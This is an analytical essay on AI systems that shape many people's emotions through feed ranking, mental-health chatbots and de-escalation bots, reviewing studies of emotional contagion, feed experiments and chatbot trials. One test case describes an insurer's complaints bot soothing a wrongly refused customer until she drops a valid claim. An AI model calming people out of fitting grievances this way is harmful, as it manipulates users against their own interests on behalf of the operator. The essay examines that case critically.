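# AI systems that regulate the emotions of many people: when benevolent influence wrongs those it calms

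## What it means for an AI system to regulate people's emotions

Emotion regulation is any attempt to change which emotions someone has, how strong they are, or how the person expresses them. People routinely regulate their own emotions and each other's, as when a parent soothes a child or a coach fires up a team. Software now does this too. Social media companies use feed ranking, which automatically determines which posts a user sees and in what order, and this can affect how users feel. People who are anxious or low talk to mental health chatbots, or use general-purpose chatbots in the same way. De-escalation bots are meant to calm arguments or angry customers.

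Much of this is benevolent influence, meaning that the people behind it want to benefit the person it affects, or people in general, whether or not it does. It may still wrong people, which is different from harming them. A doctor who lies to a patient for her own good may leave her no worse off and still treat her in a way she can rightly object to. So proof that a system makes people calmer, or even happier, would not settle whether it wrongs them.

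Many people already talk to such systems about their feelings. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, which would be just over 25 million people nationally. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The companionship figure is probably the better guide to emotional use, because advice can include help with homework. The young people who treated AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether one caused the other.

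### Regulating oneself and regulating others

The psychologist James Gross, whose work shaped the field, has changed his mind about whether the term "emotion regulation" should cover other people's emotions. He first used a definition that included them, but a few years later, in *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) limited the term to what people do with their own emotions. He called the double usage "unfortunate" because regulating others may involve quite different motives, goals and processes. He later returned to the wider definition. In *Emotion Regulation*, McRae and Gross (2020) speak of attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". Psychologists call the regulation of another person's emotions extrinsic emotion regulation, and everything an AI system does to its users' feelings belongs under that heading, if it counts as regulation at all.

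The worry behind the narrower definition remains. Someone who calms herself down chooses the goal and lives with the result, but when another party calms her, she lives with the result of a goal that may be theirs. Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2019), in *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation*, illustrate the range of motives with a student debating competition. You might make your complacent teammates anxious so that they get good grades (an altruistic motive) or so that you do (an instrumental one), and you might irritate the rival team to spoil its concentration (an antisocial one). Reeck, Ames and Ochsner (2016), in *The Social Regulation of Emotion*, suspect that self-serving motives are common, especially where people compete, but note that researchers have studied them much less than kind ones. They also point to evidence that people offer more emotional help than others ask for.

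Gross used the term "emotion regulation" without assuming that regulating emotions is good or bad. He pointed out that the same mental techniques that let a surgeon keep working can help a soldier stop seeing an enemy as human.

### Five points at which to intervene

Gross's process model sorts the ways of regulating an emotion by when they act on it. On this picture an emotion takes shape in steps. A person is in some situation, attends to part of it, gives that part a meaning, and then responds in feeling, body and behavior. Anyone who wants a different emotion can step in at five points:

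1. *Choosing the situation.* A shopper takes another route to avoid a neighbor who tells offensive jokes.
2. *Changing the situation.* Someone kept awake at 3 a.m. persuades the people next door to quiet their party.
3. *Directing attention.* An infant looks away from whatever is upsetting it. Attention can also make things worse: people who dwell on their low mood tend to stay depressed for longer.
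4. *Reinterpreting.* The form that psychologists have studied most is cognitive reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by changing how one interprets the situation that caused it.
5. *Modulating the response.* Once the emotion is under way, a person can still breathe slowly, have a drink, or keep a straight face.

Gross admitted that the boundaries between the five strategies are not sharp. A big enough change to a situation creates a new one, and distraction can have the same effect as leaving the room. Still, Nozaki and Mikolajczak show that one person can use all five on another, and the model applies fairly easily to software. The table lists what each kind of system typically does.

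| Point of intervention | Feed ranker | Mental health chatbot | De-escalation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the situation | Selects which posts a user meets at all | Suggests calling a friend, or skipping a dreaded party | Moves a public quarrel to a private channel |
| Changing the situation | Swaps a hostile post for a milder one on the same subject | Helps to plan a talk with a difficult boss | Issues a refund or corrects the error |
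| Directing attention | Puts some posts first and others far down | Draws the user away from circling one worry | Turns the talk from the insult to the next practical step |
| Reinterpreting | Does little, unless it attaches context to a post | Offers another reading of what happened | Presents a delay as a mistake rather than contempt |
| Modulating the response | Does almost nothing | Suggests slow breathing, acknowledges the feeling | Apologizes, acknowledges the anger, asks for a calmer tone |

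A feed ranker nearly always acts before an emotion starts, so the user has very little to notice. If it places an upsetting post too far down for the user to reach, the user never feels the anger that post would have caused. A chatbot usually responds to an emotion the user already feels, and the user can at least see the words that are meant to help.

Some developers now deliberately build Gross's scheme into their products. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, gives its lowest mark for emotion regulation to a bot that tells everyone to cheer up or fails to help when asked. To earn the highest mark, a bot must recognize the user's state, invite the user to try a suitable strategy (a new way of seeing the situation, a shift of attention, a change in the situation, or soothing), and offer another if that one fails. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for voice assistants, is based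 on the view that an empathetic reply should involve recognizing the user's emotion and then explicitly deciding how to regulate it. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) finds little research on such tools for online arguments and describes a project called GremoBot as a notable exception.

The stage at which a system intervenes in an emotion matters morally as well as technically. In the last column of the table, a bot that issues the refund calms the customer by removing what made her angry. A bot that apologizes warmly and explains that nobody meant any disrespect may leave her just as calm, even though she still doesn't have her money. A bot that changes only how she expresses her anger may not calm her at all. In the experiments that Gross reviewed, people who held back the outward signs of disgust or sadness felt these emotions as much as before, and their bodies became more aroused.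 If the same is true of anger, a bot that gets people to type politely may not make them any less angry.

### Effects that someone aims at, foresees or stumbles into

A system can change feelings without regulating them. Nozaki and Mikolajczak, like Reeck and colleagues, require that the regulator have the goal of changing the other person's emotion. If you arrive at a friend's house in high spirits, unaware that he has just failed an exam, and your mood cheers him up, you haven't regulated his emotion, because you weren't trying to change it. This is emotional contagion, the spread of an emotion from one person to others who are exposed to its expression.

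A software system's goal has to be found in the aims of the people who build and run it, or in the objective they gave it. An emotional effect is intended if they set out to produce it, merely foreseen if they expect it or have measured it but go ahead for other reasons, and accidental if they neither want nor expect it. An effect can move from one class to another. If engineers tune a feed for clicks and it unexpectedly enrages people, the rage is accidental until the company's analysts report it, after which the company foresees it.

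*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 consenting adult users of social media, contains both of the deliberate kinds. Its organizers tested five alternative rankers against the platforms' default order. They chose four specifically to reduce political polarization, by reordering posts or by replacing some political posts with ones that people on both sides would value. The fifth inserted news stories to improve users' knowledge of the news, but a similar ranker had lowered polarization in an earlier field experiment, so the organizers had reason to expect that effect too.

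Strictly speaking, only intended effects count as emotion regulation, but effects that are merely foreseen still matter morally. A company that knows how its ranking affects people's tempers and keeps it anyway cannot excuse itself by saying its aim was revenue.

### What is old about this, and what is new

Influence has population scale when one system or policy shapes the emotions of very many people at the same time. An engineer who changes the ranking on a large platform works at that scale, unlike a therapist with forty patients, and the change can take effect overnight.

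People have long influenced the emotions of crowds. Armies and shops play music to change the mood of everyone who hears it. Advertisers associate products with longing, envy and worry. Governments reassure the public in a crisis, as Franklin Roosevelt did in March 1933, when he told frightened Americans over the radio that their money would be safe in the reopening banks. Critics have objected to all of these practices, especially advertising, but few would say that a speech wrongs its listeners simply by calming them.

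The older cases have features that make them easier to accept. People mostly choose their own music, and playing something cheerful to lift one's spirits is self-regulation. Viewers usually know that an advertisement is an advertisement. Everyone who tuned in to Roosevelt heard the same words, so newspapers and opponents could examine and dispute them. A feed ranker or a chatbot keeps adjusting to each person, using what that person has just clicked or typed. Each user sees only her own feed or conversation, which makes it hard for anyone outside the company to know how the system affects people overall. The contrast with advertising is partly one of degree, since online advertisers have targeted individuals for years, but music and radio speeches do not respond to individual listeners.

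### Three test cases and an argument

The first test case is a feed that ranks angry posts lower. The platform hopes this will make its users less agitated and less hostile to each other, but it has not asked them. The posts stay up, though most people never scroll far enough to reach them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a similar experiment, which raised or lowered the amount of hostile political content in the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days, though these people had consented.

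The next case is a chatbot that distressed people seek out. Someone too worried to sleep opens it, explains what is wrong, and receives sympathy and a less frightening way to see the problem. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reports that people in Reddit discussions value such systems because they are always available, anonymous and free of judgment, and because confiding in them burdens nobody.

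The remaining case is a complaints bot that soothes people who have valid grievances. An insurer wrongly refuses a claim, and the furious customer writes in. The bot thanks her for her patience, says her frustration makes sense, and explains how complicated these decisions are, until she feels better and drops the matter.

The argument that systems like these wrong people has five premises:

1. They change what people feel.
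2. They do so by means that those people do not control.
3. Good aims do not license this.
4. Some of the emotions that they remove were fitting.
5. Scale makes the wrong worse.

If all five premises hold, such systems wrong at least some of the people they calm. The premises need different kinds of support, and some fit certain cases better than others. Only experiments can show how far a system changes feelings. The premise about control raises the question of manipulation, roughly an objectionable kind of influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. This premise seems to apply more clearly to the feed than to the chatbot, which the user opened herself and can close. The premise about good aims amounts to rejecting paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices or mind for that person's own good and without their consent. The insurer can hardly defend itself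 by appealing to paternalism unless it calms the customer for the customer's own sake.

An emotion is fitting when its object merits it. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills give the example of proportionate anger at a genuine moral violation, and the anger of the insurer's customer seems fitting in this sense. Some evidence suggests that designers overlook such emotions. In *From Regulation to Support*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of technologies that intervene in emotions in care settings, and found that most aimed to reduce negative feelings and increase positive ones. Yet they observe that a patient's frustration may be what moves her to press for the care she needs. As it stands, the premise about scale adds only that a wrong is repeated across many people, and the other premises have to establish that there is a wrong. Whether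 scale can also make an otherwise innocent influence wrongful is a separate and harder question.

### How large is a small effect?

Experimenters usually report how far a system changes feelings as an effect size. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose people rate their anger from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points. If users of an ordinary feed average 50 and users of a calmer feed average 46, d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

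A small effect is hard to see in any one person but can matter across a population. With a d of 0.2, someone picked at random from the calmer feed would be less angry than someone picked from the ordinary feed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds had the same effect. Suppose 100 million users' anger follows a bell curve, and the angriest 5% are angry enough to join a protest or send a threat. If the whole curve shifts down by 0.2 standard deviations, the number above that threshold falls from 5 million to about 3.3 million. This calculation doesn't distinguish people who would have protested from people who would have sent threats.

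## Emotional contagion and how far a feed changes what people feel

The first premise of the argument, applied to feeds, is that changing which posts people see changes what they feel. Much of the evidence comes from research on emotional contagion. If readers tend to catch the emotions in the posts they read, a company that chooses the posts has some influence over how readers feel.

Contagion in the strict sense requires the second person to feel the emotion, not merely show signs of it. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* illustrates this with yawning. People catch yawns from each other, but researchers class this as imitation because a change in behavior doesn't by itself prove that a feeling has spread. Research on social media has the same problem, since the largest studies of contagion there measure what people write.

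### Mimicry, appraisal and comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations of contagion, which *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* compares. In the first, people automatically copy each other's faces, voices and postures, and the copied expression then produces the matching feeling. Recordings of facial muscles support the copying step. *The spread of mind* cites evidence that people start to mimic a happy or angry face within milliseconds of seeing it. The second explanation is social appraisal, in which one person's emotion gives others information about the situation. An air passenger who sees a flight attendant look frightened may conclude that the turbulence is dangerous and become frightened for that reason.

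Appraisal seems the more natural explanation when a feed is mostly text, because text has no faces to copy. If three friends post furiously about a rent increase, a reader learns that the rent is going up and that people she trusts think it unfair. She may well become angry, but their posts have also given her a reason to be. Video includes faces and voices, so mimicry probably matters more in a feed of short clips.

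Comparison with others can push in the opposite direction. Someone who scrolls past her friends' holidays and promotions may feel worse about her own life. This isn't contagion, because her emotion differs from theirs, but it matters for ranking posts. Hiding happy posts will make readers less happy if contagion dominates, but happier if comparison does. *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (2025) reports a result from Choi and Kim that favors contagion. They found that people who viewed more positive posts on Instagram felt more positive and less negative emotion, independently of any effect of comparison. Both processes could still operate in the same reader, and an experiment on a whole feed would then measure only their net effect.

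### The Facebook experiment of 2012

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the best-known test in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English, without asking them first. Verma, the journal's editor, later expressed concern about this in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

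Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Facebook ran two parallel experiments, one withholding some positive posts from participants' feeds and the other withholding some negative posts. Each time a participant loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, fixed for each participant by their user ID. An omitted post could still appear on another viewing, and participants could also read it on the friend's own page.

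Withholding posts also shortens a feed, which might affect people regardless of what the posts contain. Each experiment therefore needed a control group whose feeds lost the same share of posts at random. The two experiments could not share a control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones. Removing 10% of the positive posts takes out 4.68% of a feed, compared with 2.24% for the same proportion of negative posts.

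Kramer and colleagues then counted words in the participants' own status updates. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The table gives the difference in the percentage of positive or negative words between each group and its matching control group. The t value is that difference relative to its statistical uncertainty, and P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

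| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change (percentage points) | t | Printed P | Printed d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −5.63 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | < 0.003 | 0.008 |

All four changes go in the direction that contagion predicts, and against the view that seeing friends' happiness mainly depresses people. They are also tiny. The largest is about one fewer positive word per thousand written. The average participant who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so at that rate she would write one fewer positive word about every five weeks. The effect on how much people wrote was more noticeable. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their control group, or six or seven fewer out of 200.

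Two of the printed figures can't be right. With a t of 2.19 and this many participants, P is about 0.03, ten times the limit the article gives. That passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but not the threshold of 0.0125 that a cautious reader might get by dividing by four to account for the four tests. The d of 0.001 is also hard to reconcile with its t value. For two groups of equal size, d is approximately 2t/√N, where N is the total number of people, here about 310,000. That formula reproduces the other three values of d but gives 0.01 for this one. The article argues that even an effect of 0.001 would matter on a site as large as Facebook, but the misprint understates its weakest effect.

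The wrong P value matters more to the argument. Kramer and colleagues argued that people were not simply echoing the words they had read, because withholding negative posts led them to write more positive words. That result, with a t of 2.19, is the least secure of the four. The matching result for negative words is firmer, so their point may hold, but the evidence for it is weaker than the article suggests.

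They also argued that readers were responding to their friends' emotions rather than to the news in the posts. They reasoned that people generally react more strongly to bad news than to good, yet withholding positive posts had about as large an effect as withholding negative ones. This is indirect evidence at best. A post about a bereavement contains both the event and the grief, so a ranker that withholds it removes both.

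### Why word counts are a poor measure of mood

A program that only looks for listed words will score "I was happy until I read this" as positive because it contains "happy", and it will make the same mistake with sarcasm. Such errors don't necessarily create a false difference between two groups, since people in both groups write this way, but they add noise that can make a real change in mood look smaller than it is.

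A worse problem is that people adjust what they write to suit what their friends are posting. Someone whose friends are all posting bad news may keep quiet about her promotion out of tact, even though she is as pleased about it as before. She would use fewer positive words, and the experiment would count this as contagion. The measure also leaves out people who read without posting, who may be affected differently.

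The experiment is strong evidence that a feed changes what people write, but only suggestive evidence that it changes what they feel. Kramer and colleagues defended the method by noting that the word lists correlate with self-reported well-being and with physiological measures. Those correlations make the lists useful for telling cheerful people from miserable ones, but they don't show that a shift of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling rather than in what people consider polite to post.

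### Rain in another city

Kramer also co-wrote *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), a study that did not alter the feed. Friends often post in similar moods, but this may be because similar people become friends, a tendency social scientists call homophily. To separate influence from similarity, the researchers needed something that changed one person's posts and had no other connection with her friends' feelings, so they used rain.

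They used 1,180 days of Facebook posts from the 100 largest US cities, sorted by the same kind of word lists. First they measured how rain affected the posts of people in the city where it fell. An average rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and raised the number of negative posts by 1.16%. Then they looked at those people's friends in other cities on days when those cities were dry. If it rains in Seattle but not in Phoenix, and people in Phoenix with friends in Seattle post more negatively that day, neither their own weather nor a lasting similarity in temperament can be the cause.

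By this method, each extra positive post led to about 1.75 extra positive posts among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post led to about 1.29 extra negative ones. Coviello and colleagues estimated that a rainy day in New York produces 1,500 additional negative posts there and about 700 more by friends elsewhere. These ratios add up the responses of all of a person's friends, so they sound much larger than anything in the Facebook experiment. For someone with 200 friends, 1.75 extra posts is less than one hundredth of a post per friend.

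The researchers tested whether tomorrow's rain in a friend's city affected today's posts, which it should not, and found no effect. They also tested whether the result might have come from people joining in a conversation about the weather. The estimates stayed substantially the same when they accounted for the number of weather-related posts.

One weakness of the method is its assumption that rain affects distant friends only through the emotion in posts. A person stuck indoors may also phone a friend or send a private message, which might change the friend's mood. Like the Facebook experiment, the study relies on words, so it can't distinguish a change in feeling from a change in tone. It supports the claim that emotional expression spreads between friends in everyday use, and a ranker could amplify or dampen that spread. But the study didn't test ranking, so it leaves open how much difference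 a new ranking would make.

### Patterns on Twitter

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed 3,800 Twitter users for a week in September 2014 without altering their feeds. For each tweet, they collected what the accounts its author followed had posted in the previous hour. They then checked whether negative tweets tended to follow hours in which those posts were unusually negative.

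For a baseline, the researchers pooled the preceding tweets from all users and sampled the pool at random. In this pool, 17.29% of tweets were negative. In the hour before someone posted a negative tweet, the share was 21.63%, or 4.34 percentage points higher. Before a positive tweet, the share of positive tweets was 4.50 points above the pool's average. Before a neutral tweet, the mix was almost exactly the same as in the pool.

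Contagion would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. When a football team loses, its supporters all complain within the hour, and each complaint follows many others that did not cause it. The random pool does not rule out homophily either. A habitually gloomy user who follows gloomy accounts will post negative tweets after seeing a more negative feed than the average user's, even if nothing she reads affects her. Ferrara and Yang acknowledged that homophily could affect the size of their results and that their software missed sarcasm and irony. In earlier tests on MySpace posts, the software had identified positive emotion with 60.6% accuracy and negative emotion with 72.8%.

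They found that a straight line relating the average emotion of what users could have read to the average emotion of what they then wrote accounted for 97.5% of the variation. That figure applies to averages over groups of tweets. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the line would predict one person's next tweet far less accurately.

Researchers still use this kind of design. *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (2026) relates the emotions in users' timelines to the emotion labels on their next posts. Labels may reflect feelings better than word counts do, but they don't show that the timeline caused the emotion. To show that, researchers have to change the feed and ask people how they feel.

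### Asking people in the middle of the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did both in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The paper reports the ten-day experiment on X mentioned earlier, which *Science* published in 2025 under another title. The 1,256 participants had agreed to install a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and a refusal to accept facts that favor the other side. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

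The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and inserted extra ones near the top in a second, with 529. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. The first three days served as a baseline, and the changes ran for the remaining seven. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw, and pushing them down cut exposure to them by 91%.

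Short surveys occasionally appeared among the posts, asking participants to rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt on a slider from 0 to 100. Reducing the number of hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68 points compared with the control group, while adding hostile posts raised anger by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Chance is unlikely to have produced both patterns.

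A five-point change is modest but not trivial. On this slider, 25 meant "a little" angry. The published regression results imply that people with an unaltered feed rated their anger at about 20, so the calmer feed reduced it by around a quarter. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier illustration, d would be about 0.25, more than ten times the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. The comparison is rough, because the Facebook experiment measured words and this one measured feelings. Piccardi and colleagues also had a much more precise way to pick out upsetting posts than the Facebook experiment's list of negative words, which would catch a friend's complaint about her cold along with a call for political violence.

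People felt less angry but not clearly calmer. Ratings of calm rose by 2.92 points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 5.99. Calm may therefore not have changed, or it may have risen moderately. Less anger need not mean more calm, since a person spared an infuriating post may feel bored or amused instead.

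The survey's position also matters, because it appeared just after a hostile post in the control group and where such a post would have been in the group with the calmer feed. The researchers therefore surveyed people when the two groups should differ most, and the average difference over a whole session on X may well be smaller.

The day after the experiment ended, participants reported how often they had felt various emotions while using social media during the past week. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on any emotion and concluded that the emotional changes seen in the feed were probably short-lived. The estimate for anger was still in the same direction, down 0.12 on a five-point scale, and its interval only just included zero, so a small effect on people's memory of the week remains possible. Attitudes to political opponents did change measurably. Participants with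 the calmer feed rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those with the more hostile feed rated them 2.48 degrees colder.

When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of all participants, including the control groups, reported no impact. The figure was 73.4% among participants for whom the extension had moved hostile posts down the feed, and 76.4% in their control group. Few people could therefore have guessed which answers would please the researchers, so it is less likely that they reported less anger for that reason. The responses also mean that a ranker can lower people's anger without their noticing.

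All the participants were American Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer, had a fair amount of politics in their feeds and took part in the summer before a presidential election. The effects might be smaller among people whose feeds contain little politics.

### Six months of altered feeds

A week is too short to show whether a different ranking changes someone's general mood. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives a better indication, because its five alternative rankers altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for several months around the 2024 election. The researchers invited the 9,386 participants to take surveys at the start, just before the vote and in January 2025, though many skipped the later surveys.

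Averaged over the five rankers, affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own side and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Participants seem to have warmed slightly to their opponents and cooled slightly toward their allies, though neither change was statistically clear on its own.

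The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being. The researchers asked how often in the past two weeks participants had felt cheerful, calm and relaxed, active, rested, and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019. That is precise enough to make an average improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations unlikely, at least for rankers and participants like these.

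People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, a decline of 0.038 standard deviations on an index of user experience. The index covered whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the ranker that added news and the one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers didn't know why, but suggested that news is often unpleasant and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued.

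The ranker most like the first test case ranked constructive posts higher and posts containing insults or moral outrage lower. It reduced affective polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, with no detectable effect on well-being and no significant decline in reported experiences. Ranking angry posts lower may make a feed's users slightly less hostile to their opponents while leaving their general mood unchanged.

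*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also included a question about anger, shown in the feed itself. Once a week participants saw one of several questions, and sometimes it was whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The rankers had no significant effect on the answers. This result is hard to compare with the one on X because the measurements differ a good deal. Few people answered the weekly question, it combined three emotions, and it did not appear where a hostile post had just been or would have been. Some of the rankers also weren't designed to remove upsetting material.

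The experiment may also have given people only a small dose of the altered feeds. It could only change feeds on computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Most people look at social media mainly on their phones, where the original rankings continued. Only 3,739 participants completed the last survey. Finally, the researchers changed what scattered individuals read without changing what everyone else posted. No experiment of this kind can measure how posts might change if a platform adopted such a ranker for all its users. People who write angry posts to attract attention, for example, might find that this no longer works and begin to write differently.

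### A yardstick: leaving the feed altogether

One way to judge these effects is to compare them with the effects of leaving a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, analyzed two experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups had the experience of leaving, but their time away differed by five weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

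Leaving Facebook improved an index of these three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. An effect of 0.060 would move a person from the median to just above the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues compared these results with psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness training, which improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in a large review of trials. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% of that average, and the effect of leaving Instagram was about 15%.

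The Facebook result is statistically secure, but the status of the Instagram result depends on whether it is corrected for the study's other outcomes. On its own, it has a P value of 0.016, which most researchers would call significant. However, the team had registered 61 outcomes in advance, almost all of them political, and with that many tests a few are likely to look significant by luck. Correcting for this raises the P value to 0.139, well above the 0.05 threshold the team had committed to. Someone interested only in emotions could reasonably reply that the number of questions about voting has no bearing on whether people felt happier. Allcott and colleagues published both figures. The dispute makes little difference to the result's use as a yardstick, because the best estimate for Instagram is small either way.

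The comparison makes the null result for well-being less surprising. If giving up Facebook entirely for five weeks improves people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, reordering the posts they see during a few minutes a day at their computers is unlikely to do more. Perhaps feeds have little influence on how people feel in general, compared with their health, work and families.

Still, a ranker could have a larger effect on people's emotions than leaving a platform does. People who left lost the posts they enjoyed as well as those that upset them, so the effects may have partly canceled out. A ranker that removed only the upsetting posts could in principle do more good than leaving, and one that favored them could do more harm. People also spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps, so they were largely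 exchanging one feed for another.

An average can also hide larger effects on some users. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for Instagram users in any other age and sex group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs further testing before it can be treated as a firm finding. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the experiment, so the participants were also unusual in being willing to leave.

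### What this evidence does for the premise

The evidence that a feed changes people's momentary feelings is fairly strong. The experiment on X used random assignment and participants' own reports of how they felt, and it both raised and lowered anger and sadness. It needs repeating on other platforms and with people who care less about politics, but it is much better evidence than the far larger Facebook experiment because it measured feelings. The studies of contagion make the finding more plausible but add little further evidence.

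There is little evidence that a feed has a lasting effect on mood. The experiment on X found no clear effect on emotions a day later, several months of altered feeds did not change average well-being, and even leaving a platform made only a small difference. Critics who say a calmer feed sedates the population go well beyond the evidence, as do companies that advertise one as good for users' mental health.

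Dislike of political opponents is closer to a standing emotional attitude than to a passing feeling or a mood. A person may hold it for years and feel it only when something brings the other party to mind. The experiments suggest that rankers can shift this attitude slightly, and that some of the shift remains after the momentary anger has gone. If so, a feed's most durable emotional effect may be on how people regard each other, which survey questions about whether they feel cheerful or relaxed won't measure.

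The first test case requires only that a feed briefly change what people feel. The anger that a calmer feed prevents might have lasted only a minute or two, and the user may feel no different by the evening. But anger often affects what people do while it lasts, such as whether they reply, sign a petition or forward the post.

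## Chatbots that console, calm and de-escalate: what trials show

A chatbot changes emotions by answering people, which makes its effects easier to test than those of a feed, which selects what people see. Researchers can give some people the chatbot and others a different chatbot or none, then ask everyone how they feel. People usually report feeling better afterwards, but how much of that improvement researchers can attribute to the chatbot depends on what the comparison group did instead.

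### From a distressed message to a calmer user

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her manager humiliated her in front of her team and she can't stop going over it. The chatbot first has to infer what she feels from her words alone, so it may misjudge someone who describes a disaster flatly or jokes about it.

It then validates the emotion by acknowledging it as understandable. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih summarize the psychologist Marsha Linehan's six levels of validation. A listener can pay full attention, restate what the person feels, put unspoken feelings into words, relate the feeling to the person's history, affirm that it makes sense in the situation, and respond as an equal human being rather than as an authority. A chatbot can write sentences that suit any of these levels, though at the last one it would be pretending to be an equal human being.

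The chatbot then tries cognitive reappraisal, for example by suggesting that the manager was under pressure herself or that one bad meeting won't decide a career. Finally, it may propose an action, such as asking the manager for a private talk, or refer the user to someone better able to help. Referral matters most if the user mentions suicide.

A language model can do all this in a single reply, and a developer can set it up with a few paragraphs of instructions. Li and Shih told OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the emotion in each message, say that it validated and shared the feeling, and help the person see the situation differently. Their example of such reappraisal was that a colleague who makes you angry may have personal troubles and need support. The instructions did not tell the chatbot to find out whether the colleague had done something wrong.

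People who use general-purpose chatbots for comfort describe some of the same steps. The Reddit users whose posts Huang and colleagues studied wrote about being validated and being asked questions that made them reflect. Some rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with the person concerned.

Language models seem to be good at reappraisal. Li and Shih describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 and human volunteers reinterpreted the same unpleasant situations. Raters who didn't know who had written each version found GPT-4's more effective and more empathetic on average. GPT-4 still did better than most of the volunteers when the researchers paid them to try harder.

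### Weeks of treatment

The strongest evidence of lasting benefit concerns chatbots built as treatments, not general assistants. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report a 2025 test of Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College developed using dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy. This therapy helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to get Therabot immediately or go on a waiting list.

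For four weeks, participants with Therabot received daily prompts to use it, and they could continue without prompts for another four. Of these participants, 95% used it. On average, they used it on 24 days, sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours in conversation. At both four and eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions had fallen more among people with Therabot than among those on the waiting list. Users rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

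Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures measure change since the start of the trial. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot, because depression often eases without treatment and people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad. Researchers can subtract that part by comparing users with people on a waiting list. If depression symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, for example, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be attributable to Therabot.

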